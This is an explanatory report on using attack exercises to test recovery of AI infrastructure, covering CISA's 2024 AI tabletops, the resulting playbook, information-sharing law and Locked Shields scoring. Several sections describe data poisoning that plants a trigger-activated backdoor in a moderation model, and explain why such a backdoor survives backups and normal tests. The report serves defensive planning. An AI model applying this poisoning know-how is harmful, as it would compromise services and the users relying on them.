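# Wargaming attacks on AI infrastructure to test recovery

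## What attack exercises are and what recovery means for an AI system

In an attack exercise, an organisation stages or imagines an attack on something it depends on, its staff respond, and observers record what worked and what failed. Armies have long rehearsed battles this way. Companies and governments adopted the method for computer security, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. The target may be an AI model or any other part of the AI infrastructure, which is everything an AI service needs to run: data centres, power, chips, networks, training data, software, credentials, staff, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Other exercises treat AI as the attacker's weapon. Exercises that focus on recovery test whether the organisation could contain the damage and restore a service that people can rely on.

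A hypothetical example shows why that last part is hard. A social network uses an AI model to screen posts. An attacker logs in with an engineer's stolen password and adds a few thousand mislabelled examples to the training data. At the next routine retraining, the model learns to approve any post containing a certain phrase. This tampering is called data poisoning, and the hidden rule is called a backdoor. Three weeks later, the attacker erases the servers. The engineers restore the previous night's backup, and within two hours the model is screening posts again with normal response times and accuracy, but it still has the backdoor because the backup contained it.

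### What an attacker can reach

The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), defines a security incident chiefly as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. This means that an attacker steals, alters or disables something. Each layer of AI infrastructure is vulnerable to all three.

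| Layer | Steal | Alter | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and cooling | Remove drives or equipment | Change power or cooling settings | Cut the power, damage the building |
| Chips and networks | Use the owner's computing time, intercept traffic | Tamper with a device's built-in software | Flood or disconnect the network |
| Data, including documents the model consults | Copy confidential records | Add false or mislabelled examples | Delete or encrypt the data |
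| Model weights | Copy the files, or imitate the model from its answers | Plant a backdoor | Delete the saved copies |
| Software, including a model's standing instructions | Copy code and instructions | Replace a library with a malicious version | Overload or crash the service |
| Credentials and permissions | Take passwords and access keys | Give an account or a model wider access | Lock administrators out |
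| Staff | Trick someone into revealing a secret | Trick or bribe someone into making a change | Keep the people who know the system away from it |

Most real attacks span more than one row. In the example, the stolen password gave access to the data, and the data changed the weights. An attack can also come through software, data or a model that the organisation obtained from someone else (a supply-chain attack).

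The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published a longer catalogue in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which sorts incidents into those affecting data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Much of the user-interaction group concerns attackers using AI, for instance to write phishing emails. The infrastructure group covers break-ins, abuse of a service's interface and attacks on software libraries. It has no entry for a damaged building or a severed power line, so an organisation that drew its scenarios only from this list would never rehearse a physical attack.

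### From discussion to live systems

Cyber exercises vary widely, and their names are used loosely. Colbert, Kott and Knachel (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming*, classify them along three dimensions. Breadth runs from purely technical questions to the whole business, including lawyers, finance staff and press officers. Scale runs from a single web server to a multinational company. Realism runs from pencil and paper, through computer simulation and emulated networks, to attacks on systems in daily use. Realism probably matters most for testing recovery, because it determines whether anyone has to restore anything.

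Every kind of attack exercise differs from the more familiar red-team test, or penetration test, in which friendly attackers look for a way into a system and report the weaknesses they find. (With AI models, "red teaming" often means trying to get a model to produce output it should refuse.) A penetration test can end once the attackers get in, but a recovery exercise is mainly about what happens after that.

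The tabletop exercise is the least realistic kind. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), still used as a reference, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks staff what they would do, without deploying any equipment. Tabletops are cheap. According to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), they need only pen and paper or ordinary office software and last from a few hours to a few days. They are good at uncovering missing decisions, such as nobody knowing who may switch off the model, but they will not uncover software flaws, which red-team tests are meant to find. Their weakness is that staff can say "we would restore from backup" without having to show that they can.

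Some discussion-based exercises include an opponent. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the doctrine that many American exercises follow, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It classes games as discussion-based exercises, often with two or more teams, in which players make decisions and then face the consequences. That is close to what people usually mean by "wargame", though they also use the word for nearly everything else in this section.

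In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated working environment instead of describing them. An engineer at the social network would phone the people on the real on-call list, open a copy of the deployment tool and load a saved model onto isolated machines. The organisers announce that a break-in has happened, so no red team needs to carry one out. FEMA also has a smaller exercise, the drill, which covers a single operation. CoSAI recommends that AI teams get similar hands-on practice in reading logs, containing an attack and checking recovery procedures, with someone timing the response.

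A live-fire exercise adds a real attack, in which a red team tries to break working computer systems on a closed practice network while defenders protect them. The red team does much the same work as in a penetration test, but the result depends on what the defenders noticed, what they kept running, and how fast they repaired the rest. These exercises are limited by what the practice network can reproduce. Organisers routinely copy a company's web servers, but few could afford a replica of a training cluster with thousands of chips.

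Tests on production systems, the ones that serve real users, are the most realistic, but if recovery fails, those users lose the service. Grance and colleagues would not call these tests exercises. In their vocabulary, an exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether a plan is sound, while a test measures whether equipment works as the plan requires, for example by removing power from a system. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, a short guide from the American research institute, lists several tools for testing production systems, including Chaos Monkey, which Netflix built to switch off its own servers at random. Testers know the fault in advance and want to find out how long the service takes to come back, whereas a red team on a production system looks for an unknown way in.

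FEMA advises organisations to run a series of exercises over several years, each more complex than the last. This seems sensible for AI, because a company has little to gain from wiping a server as a test until it has decided, in a tabletop exercise, which saved model it would restore.

### The parts of an exercise

Planning starts with an objective, which FEMA wants to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Improve our readiness for AI incidents" doesn't meet most of those criteria. A usable objective for the social network might be to restore a screening model within eight hours and show how the team knows that the model predates the poisoning.

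For the scenario, Colbert and colleagues recommend preparing at least two attacks: the one this adversary would most likely carry out, and a less likely one that would do the most damage. To help with the choice, they calculate what each side can expect to gain. If an attacker has probability *p*₁ of passing the first layer of defence, *p*₂ of passing the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the target is the product of these, *P*. If the target is worth *b* and the attack costs *C*ₐ, the attacker's expected gain is *bP* − *C*ₐ. The defender, who spends *C*_d on protection, can expect *b*(1 − *P*) − *C*_d. With three layers at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, *P* is 0.1, so a target worth $10 million is worth $1 million to the attacker before costs. A new control that halves one of the probabilities saves the defender $500,000 on average, before the cost of the control. Repeating the calculation for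 every pairing of attack and defence produces a table that each side can use to pick a strategy.

The model is intended only for games and assumes that both sides know everything about the system. Its formula can help planners choose an attack, but a more basic limitation is that it has no term for recovery. The defender loses all of *b* as soon as the attacker passes the last layer, whether the service returns in an hour or a month.

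The organisers then assign roles. Usually a red team attacks, a blue team defends, and a white cell runs the exercise and rules on outcomes. The blue team should include the people who would be involved in a real incident. In CoSAI's sample allocation of duties, an AI engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, lawyers advise, and communications staff are told. NIST's incident guidance also recommends including relevant suppliers in planning and recovery. A company that rents its computing or its model can hardly rehearse restoration without the supplier.

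During play, the organisers release injects, which are pieces of new information, such as an email, a news article or an alarm, that force a decision. FEMA calls the full script the master scenario events list, and controllers use it to keep the action within bounds. At the social network, an alarm might report the erased servers at 09:00. At 11:00, with the backup restored, a journalist sends screenshots of banned posts that all contain the same phrase. At 13:00, an analyst finds the altered training data and dates it to three weeks earlier. The last inject is the one that tests recovery, because the players can no longer rely on the backup.

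Vykopal and colleagues selected 14 papers on tabletop exercises for detailed review. Most of the papers that described the exercise format used a fixed series of injects. One of the 14 papers argues that such exercises misrepresent emergencies, because problems in an emergency often have no obvious solution, and proposes that participants bring their own unsolved problems.

Adjudication is how the organisers decide what follows from a participant's move. FEMA allows them to script the outcomes or rule on them during the exercise. On a live system, they can observe many outcomes directly, such as whether a backup loads. In a discussion, the white cell has to decide, and a lenient one can spoil the result without noticing. If the script assumes that the backup works, the exercise can't test whether it does. Another paper in the same review finds that facilitators can set a group back by intervening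 wrongly or by failing to intervene when needed.

In FEMA's sequence, the players discuss the exercise immediately after it ends, in a "hotwash", and the staff who ran and observed it then hold a debrief. The staff's notes go into an after-action report, which records strengths, failures and what to fix. NIST asks for the same kind of report after a real incident, so an organisation could, at least in principle, compare its exercises with its emergencies.

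Repair is the easiest part to neglect. FEMA's doctrine applies the same five criteria to corrective actions as to objectives, and FEMA (2020) also mentions root-cause analysis. "Review backup policy" is a weaker action than "By 1 March, the data team stores a signed copy of each training set where the training system cannot change it", which somebody can check. The organisation then runs the exercise again to see whether the repair works. Grance and colleagues cite a rule requiring US federal agencies to test or exercise their contingency and incident plans at least once a year. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletops for AI teams.

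### Resilience, recovery objectives and dwell time

Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during an attack and to restore the rest afterwards. This assumes that some attacks succeed. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, bases its advice on the premise that AI incidents will inevitably occur, and therefore asks for measures that limit the impact and speed up recovery. NIST describes a similar change in computer security generally, where responders used to finish most incidents within a day or two but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

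Owners usually express what they can tolerate as two numbers. The recovery time objective is the longest interruption of a service that the owner will accept. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work or data, measured in time, that the owner can accept losing. A company that backs up every midnight can lose up to a day's work, so it can't promise a recovery point objective shorter than 24 hours.

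That reasoning works for fires and power cuts, where everything saved before the event is sound, but it fails after an intrusion. Any copy made during the dwell time, the period between a compromise and its discovery, may also be compromised. The owner needs a known-good version, meaning the latest copy of a system, dataset or model that someone can show to predate the attack or to be unaffected by it. The social network had a backup less than a day old, but its known-good model was at least three weeks old. Failover, moving the service to other machines or another site, would not have helped either, because the second site would have been running the same poisoned model.

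NIST's guidance calls for responders to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to check the restored system before returning it to production. It also calls for explicit criteria for declaring recovery over. These steps take time, and NIST acknowledges the tension between returning quickly to operation and investigating thoroughly. An exercise therefore needs to record both when the service came back and when the team had grounds to trust what it had restored.

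### Why a running AI service may be unsafe to trust

The second check is often manageable for ordinary software. Engineers can compare each program file with the publisher's original, and a match is good evidence that nobody has tampered with it. They can run the same comparison on a file of model weights, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody saved it, and the model may already have been compromised by then.

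Normal behaviour doesn't show that a model is clean either, because a competent backdoor leaves ordinary performance alone and acts only when its trigger appears. CoSAI advises teams to recreate or retrain a compromised model from trusted baselines, and to check it against thresholds for performance and fairness before it goes fully live. These checks are worth doing, but a backdoored model could pass them all unless one of the test inputs happened to contain the trigger. The difficult part of following the advice is establishing which baseline can be trusted.

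A clean replay of the attack is also weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents explains that responders traditionally repeat the input that caused a failure, fix the fault and confirm that the failure has gone, but an AI model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. If a trigger still works in one attempt out of ten, twenty replays in a row will all be clean about 12 per cent of the time. Because organisations may be unable to reproduce a model's outputs, CoSAI wants them to keep the raw outputs and to copy the weights before containment begins.

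Restoring clean weights also leaves the other layers of the system unchanged. If the poisoned examples remain in the training data, the next retraining brings the backdoor back. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, recommends restoring earlier versions of the model and potentially the dataset. Many services also draw on a store of documents or keep a memory of past conversations, and an attacker can plant instructions in either. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* raises three questions: whether to roll back the model, purge the memory or rebuild the document database. A team that does not know where the tampering happened may have to do all three.

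Permissions are the easiest thing to overlook, especially with AI agents, systems that act through other software by sending emails, running code or moving money. An agent can have sound weights and clean data and still hold an access right that the attacker gave it. NIST's draft lists narrowing a model's access to data, tools and networks as one response to an AI incident. In the abstract of a talk at a NIST event (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containing an agent depends more on what it is authorized to do than on where it sits in the network. He also argues that recovery has to produce evidence for those who govern the system, as well as repaired software. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks distinctive. Still, the point about authority seems right, because disconnecting one server does little if the agent's access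 keys work from another.

Retraining from data of known origin is the most thorough remedy. It may take an afternoon for a small screening model, but for a large language model it can take weeks or months and a great deal of computing. Going back to an older version is faster, but it discards whatever the model has learned since, including any safety fixes. In the meantime, CoSAI and NIST's draft both allow for the owner to run a reduced service, with tighter filters, fewer permissions and people checking the output. The social network could keep processing posts with a month-old model and human reviewers while its engineers work out which training data they can still trust.

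## The US government's 2024 tabletop exercises on AI security incidents

In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American critical infrastructure, held two tabletop exercises on how companies and public agencies should share information after an attack on an AI system. Such information may help engineers work out which training data they can still trust. The supplier of a dataset may know when somebody altered it, and another company may have faced the same attack a month earlier. The main product of the exercises was a guide to sharing information, which CISA published in January 2025. The guide relies on a federal law that has lapsed twice since then.

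### Four hours in Reston

CISA held the first exercise on 13 June 2024 and called it the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies for planning against cyberattacks, led the session. Participants came from AI developers such as OpenAI, from chip and cloud suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, from security firms, and from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other federal agencies. CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies took part.

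This guest list suited CISA's plan to write a playbook for handling AI incidents jointly, which required hearing what each side would want from the other. It was probably less suited to testing recovery. The company representatives whom CISA quoted afterwards were mostly chief executives and senior security staff, whereas the engineers who look after the training data and deployment tools are the people who restore a model. If the other attendees held similar jobs to those quoted, few would have known offhand whether an earlier version of a model could still be loaded. CISA also did not include the companies that build AI into critical infrastructure until the second exercise.

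CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the web page for both exercises, lists four objectives:

- explore the opportunities for sharing information about incidents that involve an AI-enabled system;
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages;
- identify improvements in response plans, information sharing and organisational resilience, both during and after a significant incident;
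- assess what the federal government, industry and international partners can offer and what they need when they work together on such incidents.

Only the third of the four objectives covers recovery, under "resilience". None of the four would meet FEMA's criterion that an objective should be measurable, since no observer could tell afterwards whether the players had explored enough. Such objectives are reasonable for an exercise meant to collect material for a playbook, but they left no way to pass or fail, and the exercise produced no recovery time to compare with that of a later exercise.

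### Sixty-four days of scenario

CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time, which is standard practice for tabletops, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. It later published the scenario on the series page. One strand of the scenario concerns an AI filter that screens an organisation's incoming mail, and the other an untrusted chat model.

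The scenario opens with an alert about phishing, meaning messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. The players also learn about the chat model and that the organisation has retrained its mail filter. At this stage they have no proof that anyone has attacked an AI system. Phishing messages get past sound filters every day, and retraining on badly chosen examples can make a filter worse.

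On Day 5 the players receive confirmation that the filter is at fault, but they don't learn why until Day 8, when the organisation finds a poisoned dataset. (The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, also began in a data pipeline.) On Day 9 it finds a model that is leaking information, so it must deal with a loss of confidentiality as well as the tampering. It shuts off the filter and briefs its board on Day 21. The decisions after that, up to Day 64, are mostly about what to share and with whom.

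The exercise fits 64 days into four hours, which leaves less than four minutes per simulated day, even before subtracting the opening and closing remarks. This pace is normal for a tabletop, but it limits the discussion to decisions that people can make from what they already know, because nobody has time to look anything up.

The scenario has three modules, and new government players join in the third without knowing what has happened so far. This puts them in the position of a public agency in a real incident, which usually can't see inside a company's network and knows only what the company has chosen to report and what it has heard elsewhere. Officials who had sat through the first two modules would already know about the poisoned dataset and could fill the gaps in a poor briefing without noticing. Those who arrive uninformed have to ask about anything the briefing leaves out. If a company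 tells them that its filter has failed but doesn't name the dataset, they can't warn other users of the same data, and everyone at the table can see that the omission is the reason.

The device tests a handover between people. A tabletop can test this directly because the players have to explain the incident to someone who doesn't understand it, whereas they only talk about restoring a filter without doing it.

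### What the players could learn about restoring the filter

Most of the questions about recovery come on Day 21, when the organisation has known for 16 days that the filter is at fault and for 13 days that a dataset is poisoned. Most of the other questions concern detection and information sharing.

A discussion at that point can still uncover missing decisions. The security team and the mail team may each have expected the other to switch off the filter. They may disagree about what should screen the mail while it is off. Board members may ask when the filter will be back and discover that nobody has set a recovery time objective for it. Gaps like these delay real recoveries, and an organisation can easily close them once it notices them.

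The exercise could not show whether anyone was able to restore the filter. There are three obvious ways to do it, and each depends on facts that no discussion can supply:

- **Go back to the version from before the retraining.** This works if somebody kept that version, if it still runs with the current mail software, and if the poisoned data had not already entered an earlier round of training.
- **Remove the poisoned examples and retrain.** The team needs a way to tell the bad examples from the good ones. Finding one poisoned dataset does not prove that the others are clean.
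- **Replace the filter with a different product or with simple rules.** This avoids the question of trust in the old model, but somebody has to install the replacement and find out how much legitimate mail it blocks.

None of the three would deal with the messages that the filter had already let through. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation receives 1,000 phishing messages a day, and that a sound filter catches 99 per cent of them while the poisoned one catches 95 per cent. The poisoned filter then delivers 40 extra messages a day, or 640 between Day 5 and Day 21, and some recipients will have typed their passwords into a false login page. A complete recovery would include searching the mailboxes, resetting passwords and checking what the attacker did in any account he entered. Most of the harm from leaving the filter on for 16 days is therefore outside the AI system.

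In the published timeline, the filter stays on until Day 21, even if a player argues on Day 5 for shutting it off at once. Unless the facilitators departed from the script, a quick team and a slow team would have reached Day 21 in the same position. A fixed timeline suits an exercise about information sharing, because everyone discusses the same facts at the same moment, but it is a poor way to find out how much harm a faster decision would have prevented.

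Recovery is different again for the leaking model, because the organisation can switch it off and install another but can't retrieve the information that has leaked. It has to work out what the model exposed, cancel any exposed passwords or access keys, and tell the people affected. An old backup doesn't help with any of these tasks, so an exercise that treated "restore the AI systems" as a single task would miss them.

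The organisers could have come closer to testing recovery without touching a live system. They might have asked each company, a week ahead, to find the previous version of one model it runs and bring the date it was saved. Presumably some companies would have found a date and others would not, which would have given CISA a little evidence about how often a known-good version exists.

Little is public about what the exercise revealed. CISA's page for the series includes the first scenario but no after-action report, so the evidence consists of remarks by people who took part. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that it let participants discuss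 current threats and think about future ones. The enthusiastic quotations in CISA's announcement carry less weight because some came from firms that sell AI security, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. Romans's claim is modest and easy to believe. Knowing whom to contact is useful in a crisis, though contact lists go out of date as people change jobs.

### A second exercise and a playbook

The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an incident in financial services. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted it at its San Francisco headquarters. More than 90 experts attended, including representatives of the financial sector. CISA tested a draft of the playbook there with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their own work.

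Bringing in these operators was an improvement, at least for testing recovery. A bank that uses another company's model to flag fraudulent payments has a harder problem than the model's developer, because it has to keep payments moving while the model is off and may have to rely on the supplier to say which version is clean. It is unclear whether the players discussed this, because CISA has published only the first of the two scenarios. Scale AI's account mentions conversations about monitoring, detection and incident response, but gives no detail on how the players would have restored a service.

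On 14 January 2025 CISA released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, two weeks after its original end-of-2024 target. CISA credited the insights of about 150 specialists who had taken part in the two exercises. That is roughly the sum of the two attendance figures, so some people may have been counted twice.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems. The inclusion of other systems goes beyond a plain reading of NIST's general definition. For example, if a poisoned email filter let through messages that an attacker used to break into mail accounts, the playbook's definition would cover the accounts as well as the filter.

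Most of the playbook is practical advice on communication. Its checklists list what a company should include when it reports an AI incident or vulnerability, and other passages explain what CISA may do with the information. Checklists are a sensible answer to the problem that the uninformed officials exposed in the third module, because a tired engineer is more likely to name the affected dataset if it is on a checklist.

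Sharing information under the playbook is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty under it for keeping quiet. The playbook also covers only cybersecurity, not AI safety topics. The 2024 scenario shows how hard that boundary can be to apply early in an incident. Until Day 8, the organisation had a filter that was performing badly after retraining, which might have been an ordinary engineering failure. A company that waited for proof of an attack before consulting the playbook would have lost the first week.

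The playbook could help companies find a known-good version to recover from. If three companies report trouble with the same dataset, and one can show that its copy from early March was clean, the other two can use that date to look for clean copies of their own. The playbook doesn't explain how to restore a system, so a company that wants a procedure for replacing a poisoned model has to look elsewhere, for instance in CoSAI's framework.

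### The playbook and the exercises since 2025

When CISA released the playbook, its then director, Jen Easterly, called for regular updates, and the agency described it as a living document. No revised edition seems to have appeared. CISA has since archived the press release, under a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy or programmes. Agencies routinely archive old press releases, so this doesn't mean CISA has withdrawn the playbook, but it leaves companies unsure whether the procedures still describe what CISA would do.

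The series appears to have ended after two exercises, as the public record shows no announcement of a third. In September 2025 the series page still listed only the 2024 exercises and described the playbook as something CISA was going to write, although CISA had published it eight months earlier. FEMA advises making each exercise harder than the last, so the natural next step would have been a functional exercise in which companies used the checklists to report a simulated incident and then carried out a recovery.

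Official interest in the subject has continued, but much of it has moved away from CISA. PubKGroup's *Trump AI Plan Calls for Cybersecurity Assessments, Threat Info-Sharing* reported that the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for more information sharing, risk evaluations and guidance on AI threats. In 2026 the White House set up an AI task force whose work includes cybersecurity. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the group, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on Reuters. The 2024 exercises dealt with attacks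 on AI systems, and a reporting scheme designed for AI-powered attacks may not collect the right information about those.

CISA still helps defend the government's own systems. A June 2026 executive order required it to issue binding directives to federal agencies, and it soon set deadlines as short as three days for fixing the most dangerous software flaws. But its work with outsiders seems to have shrunk. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was sending fewer alerts, and blamed lower staffing and funding. If the main benefit of the first exercise was that companies and officials learned whom to call, some of that benefit has probably been lost.

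### The law that protects companies when they share

A company that reports a poisoned dataset risks customers using the report against it in court, journalists obtaining it through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators objecting to competitors sharing information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (known as "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA) reduces these risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share threat information under the Act are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. Companies must first remove personally identifiable information. This would take some work for the organisation in the June 2024 scenario, since whatever leaked from a model may well contain names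 and addresses.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. Its protections have lapsed and been restored.

| Period | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force | Original ten-year term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | No renewal during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Bill that reopened the government |
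| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | No renewal in time |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Annual spending bill |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Stopgap spending bill |

The dates of the two gaps come from CISA's guidance, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Their legal effect is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. A company that shared information during a gap may therefore have gained protection afterwards, but it could not have counted on that at the time.

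It is hard to say how much the uncertainty has harmed sharing. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share if the Act expired. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI now lets attackers exploit software flaws at machine speed and that defenders need legal certainty to keep up. The signatories included the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Their support is unsurprising, since their members benefit from protection against lawsuits.

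Daniel's observation is more informative because he watches the exchange of information every day. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. His members were already sharing before the first lapse, and a ten-year-old habit can survive a few weeks without legal cover. An AI company that has never reported an incident has no such habit, so if Daniel is right about newcomers, the lapses may have discouraged sharing most among the organisations that the 2024 exercises were trying to bring in.

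Even when it is in force, the Act fits AI imperfectly, since its text does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks one could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The federal sharing programme built on the Act defines an indicator as a technical artifact or observation suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or already done. The digital fingerprint of a poisoned file seems to fit that definition easily. A message such as "our filter got worse after the March retraining, and the February version seems fine" fits less obviously, although it may be the most useful information for another victim choosing what to restore.

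*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by Congress's audit office, the GAO, focuses on AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. According to Bureaucracy Times, it also reports experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to voluntarily share information about AI tools, and it lists long-term liability protection among 16 policy options.

A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The House of Representatives put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long renewal without a provision that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Top cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a renewal without conditions. Starks noted at the start of November that the standoff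 had lasted more than a year. Without further action, the protections expire again on 11 December 2026.

A 2022 law requires certain operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The Congressional Research Service treats this law and the one behind the voluntary system as complements, because the compulsory reports will be occasional and will go only from industry to government. A second company with the same poisoned dataset in its backups would still depend on someone choosing to warn it.

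## Large cyber defence exercises: Locked Shields, Crossed Swords and Cyber Storm

CISA's 2024 tabletop exercises did not test whether anyone could restore a poisoned mail filter, because nobody touched a machine. Some much larger exercises come closer to testing recovery. In Locked Shields, a live-fire exercise, defenders repair working computers while a red team keeps attacking them. In Cyber Storm, staff at more than 200 organisations acted out their response from their own workplaces. Neither exercise seems to have included an AI model as a target, but AI services depend on electricity, networks and cloud accounts, and the exercises give some evidence of how well people recover those.

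### How Locked Shields runs

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has organised Locked Shields every year since 2010. In April 2026 the exercise brought together more than 4,000 experts from 41 nations in 16 blue teams, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The teams take part remotely from their own countries.

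In the Locked Shields scenario, each team is a rapid-reaction unit sent to help Berylia, a fictitious ally. The team takes charge of a simulated country's computers and defends them for two days against about 8,000 attacks. That figure may be CCDCOE's total for all the teams, in which case each team faces about 500. The targets in 2026 included power grids, 5G networks, satellite and battle management systems and, for the first time, an election system.

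Most of the practice network consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business hosted more than half of them and supplied more than 50 cloud accounts, each with several applications to defend. The power grid also included real equipment. SANS Institute, a training company that built part of the grid, lists 69 physical control devices alongside 99 virtual machines. The organisers linked the teams' grids, so when one team's generator failed, neighbouring teams ran short of power too.

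The teams get familiarisation days to explore the network before the attacks begin. The best public account of what they do next is *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis that combines interviews with the official report on the 2024 exercise. Two of the four teams in the thesis had planned their first half-hour in detail, and all four used scripts to automate part of the work. Speed matters because the red team knows the network's weaknesses in advance. One interviewee argued that closing 19 of 20 holes was worth no more than closing none, since the attackers would use the twentieth.

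The red team combines automated and manual attacks and hits several systems at once. A user simulation team plays the ordinary employees, who ask for help when something stops working. Some members of the blue team write situation reports, give legal advice and handle the media. In *Locked Shields 2026*, Carson (2026), an observer who had been a defender in earlier years, describes teams that had to choose between fixing a weakness, investigating an alert, restoring a service, saving evidence and briefing their leaders.

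### What the points reward

Scoring software regularly checks whether each required service is available and deducts points when it isn't. Teams also lose points when attacks succeed, and earn points for forensic work and the quality of their reports. Tammsoo gives the official 2024 scores of four of the 18 teams, including the winner, and the average for all 18.

| Category | Average team | Winning team |
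|---|---|---|
| Availability of services | 15,420 | 16,463 |
| Usability of the defended systems | 8,667 | 10,371 |
| Legal reports | 12,226 | 14,478 |
| Situation reports | 8,904 | 9,197 |
| Forensic investigation | 7,608 | 8,518 |
| Threat intelligence reports | 5,347 | 4,792 |
| Strategic communications | 5,192 | 4,667 |
| Successful attacks on computers, networks and websites | −8,938 | −4,658 |
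| Resetting machines | −350 | −350 |
| Organisers' discretion | −44 | −425 |
| **Total** | **54,246** | **63,053** |

The average team earned half of its points, before deductions, from reports, legal work and communications, so a team that repaired every server but did none of this work would have scored badly.

No scoring category measures restoration directly. A team that brings a service back stops losing availability points. If the deduction is proportional to downtime, a team loses the same number of points for one two-hour outage as for 24 five-minute outages, even though the long outage might mean that nobody had a backup and the short ones might mean that somebody had misconfigured a firewall.

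Teams can reset a compromised machine to its initial state, but they lose points for doing so. Some penalty makes sense, because teams could otherwise undo attacks without understanding them, though it also discourages a step that real responders often need to take. In Locked Shields, a reset brings back the weaknesses that the red team knows about, so it does not restore a known-good version. Resets may have been rare in 2024. Tammsoo lists an average penalty of 350 points, but the listed averages add up to the average total only if the average penalty across all 18 teams was about 136. That figure would fit seven teams losing 350 points each and the other 11 losing none.

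The winning team did carry out one proper recovery, a manual failover. After losing a machine, it restored the application from a backup onto another machine and changed the address records to send users there. The thesis doesn't record how long this took. The scoring software presumably logged when the service went down and when it came back, so the organisers may well have restoration times for hundreds of such outages.

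Another team isolated its web applications from the rest of the network instead of repairing their code. The attackers could not bring the web servers down, and the team finished only 95 availability points behind the winner. But the applications remained open to defacement and data leaks, and the team lost more than twice as many points to successful web attacks as the winner did. The scores showed this difference because the exercise counted successful attacks separately from uptime. An exercise with a backdoored AI service would also need a separate measure of attacks, because the service could stay available while compromised.

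The winner beat the average by 8,807 points. Nearly half of that margin came from suffering fewer successful attacks, and about an eighth came from better availability. So in 2024, at least, a team could gain more by keeping attackers out than by recovering faster. This may have changed, because CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) announced a redesigned scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience.

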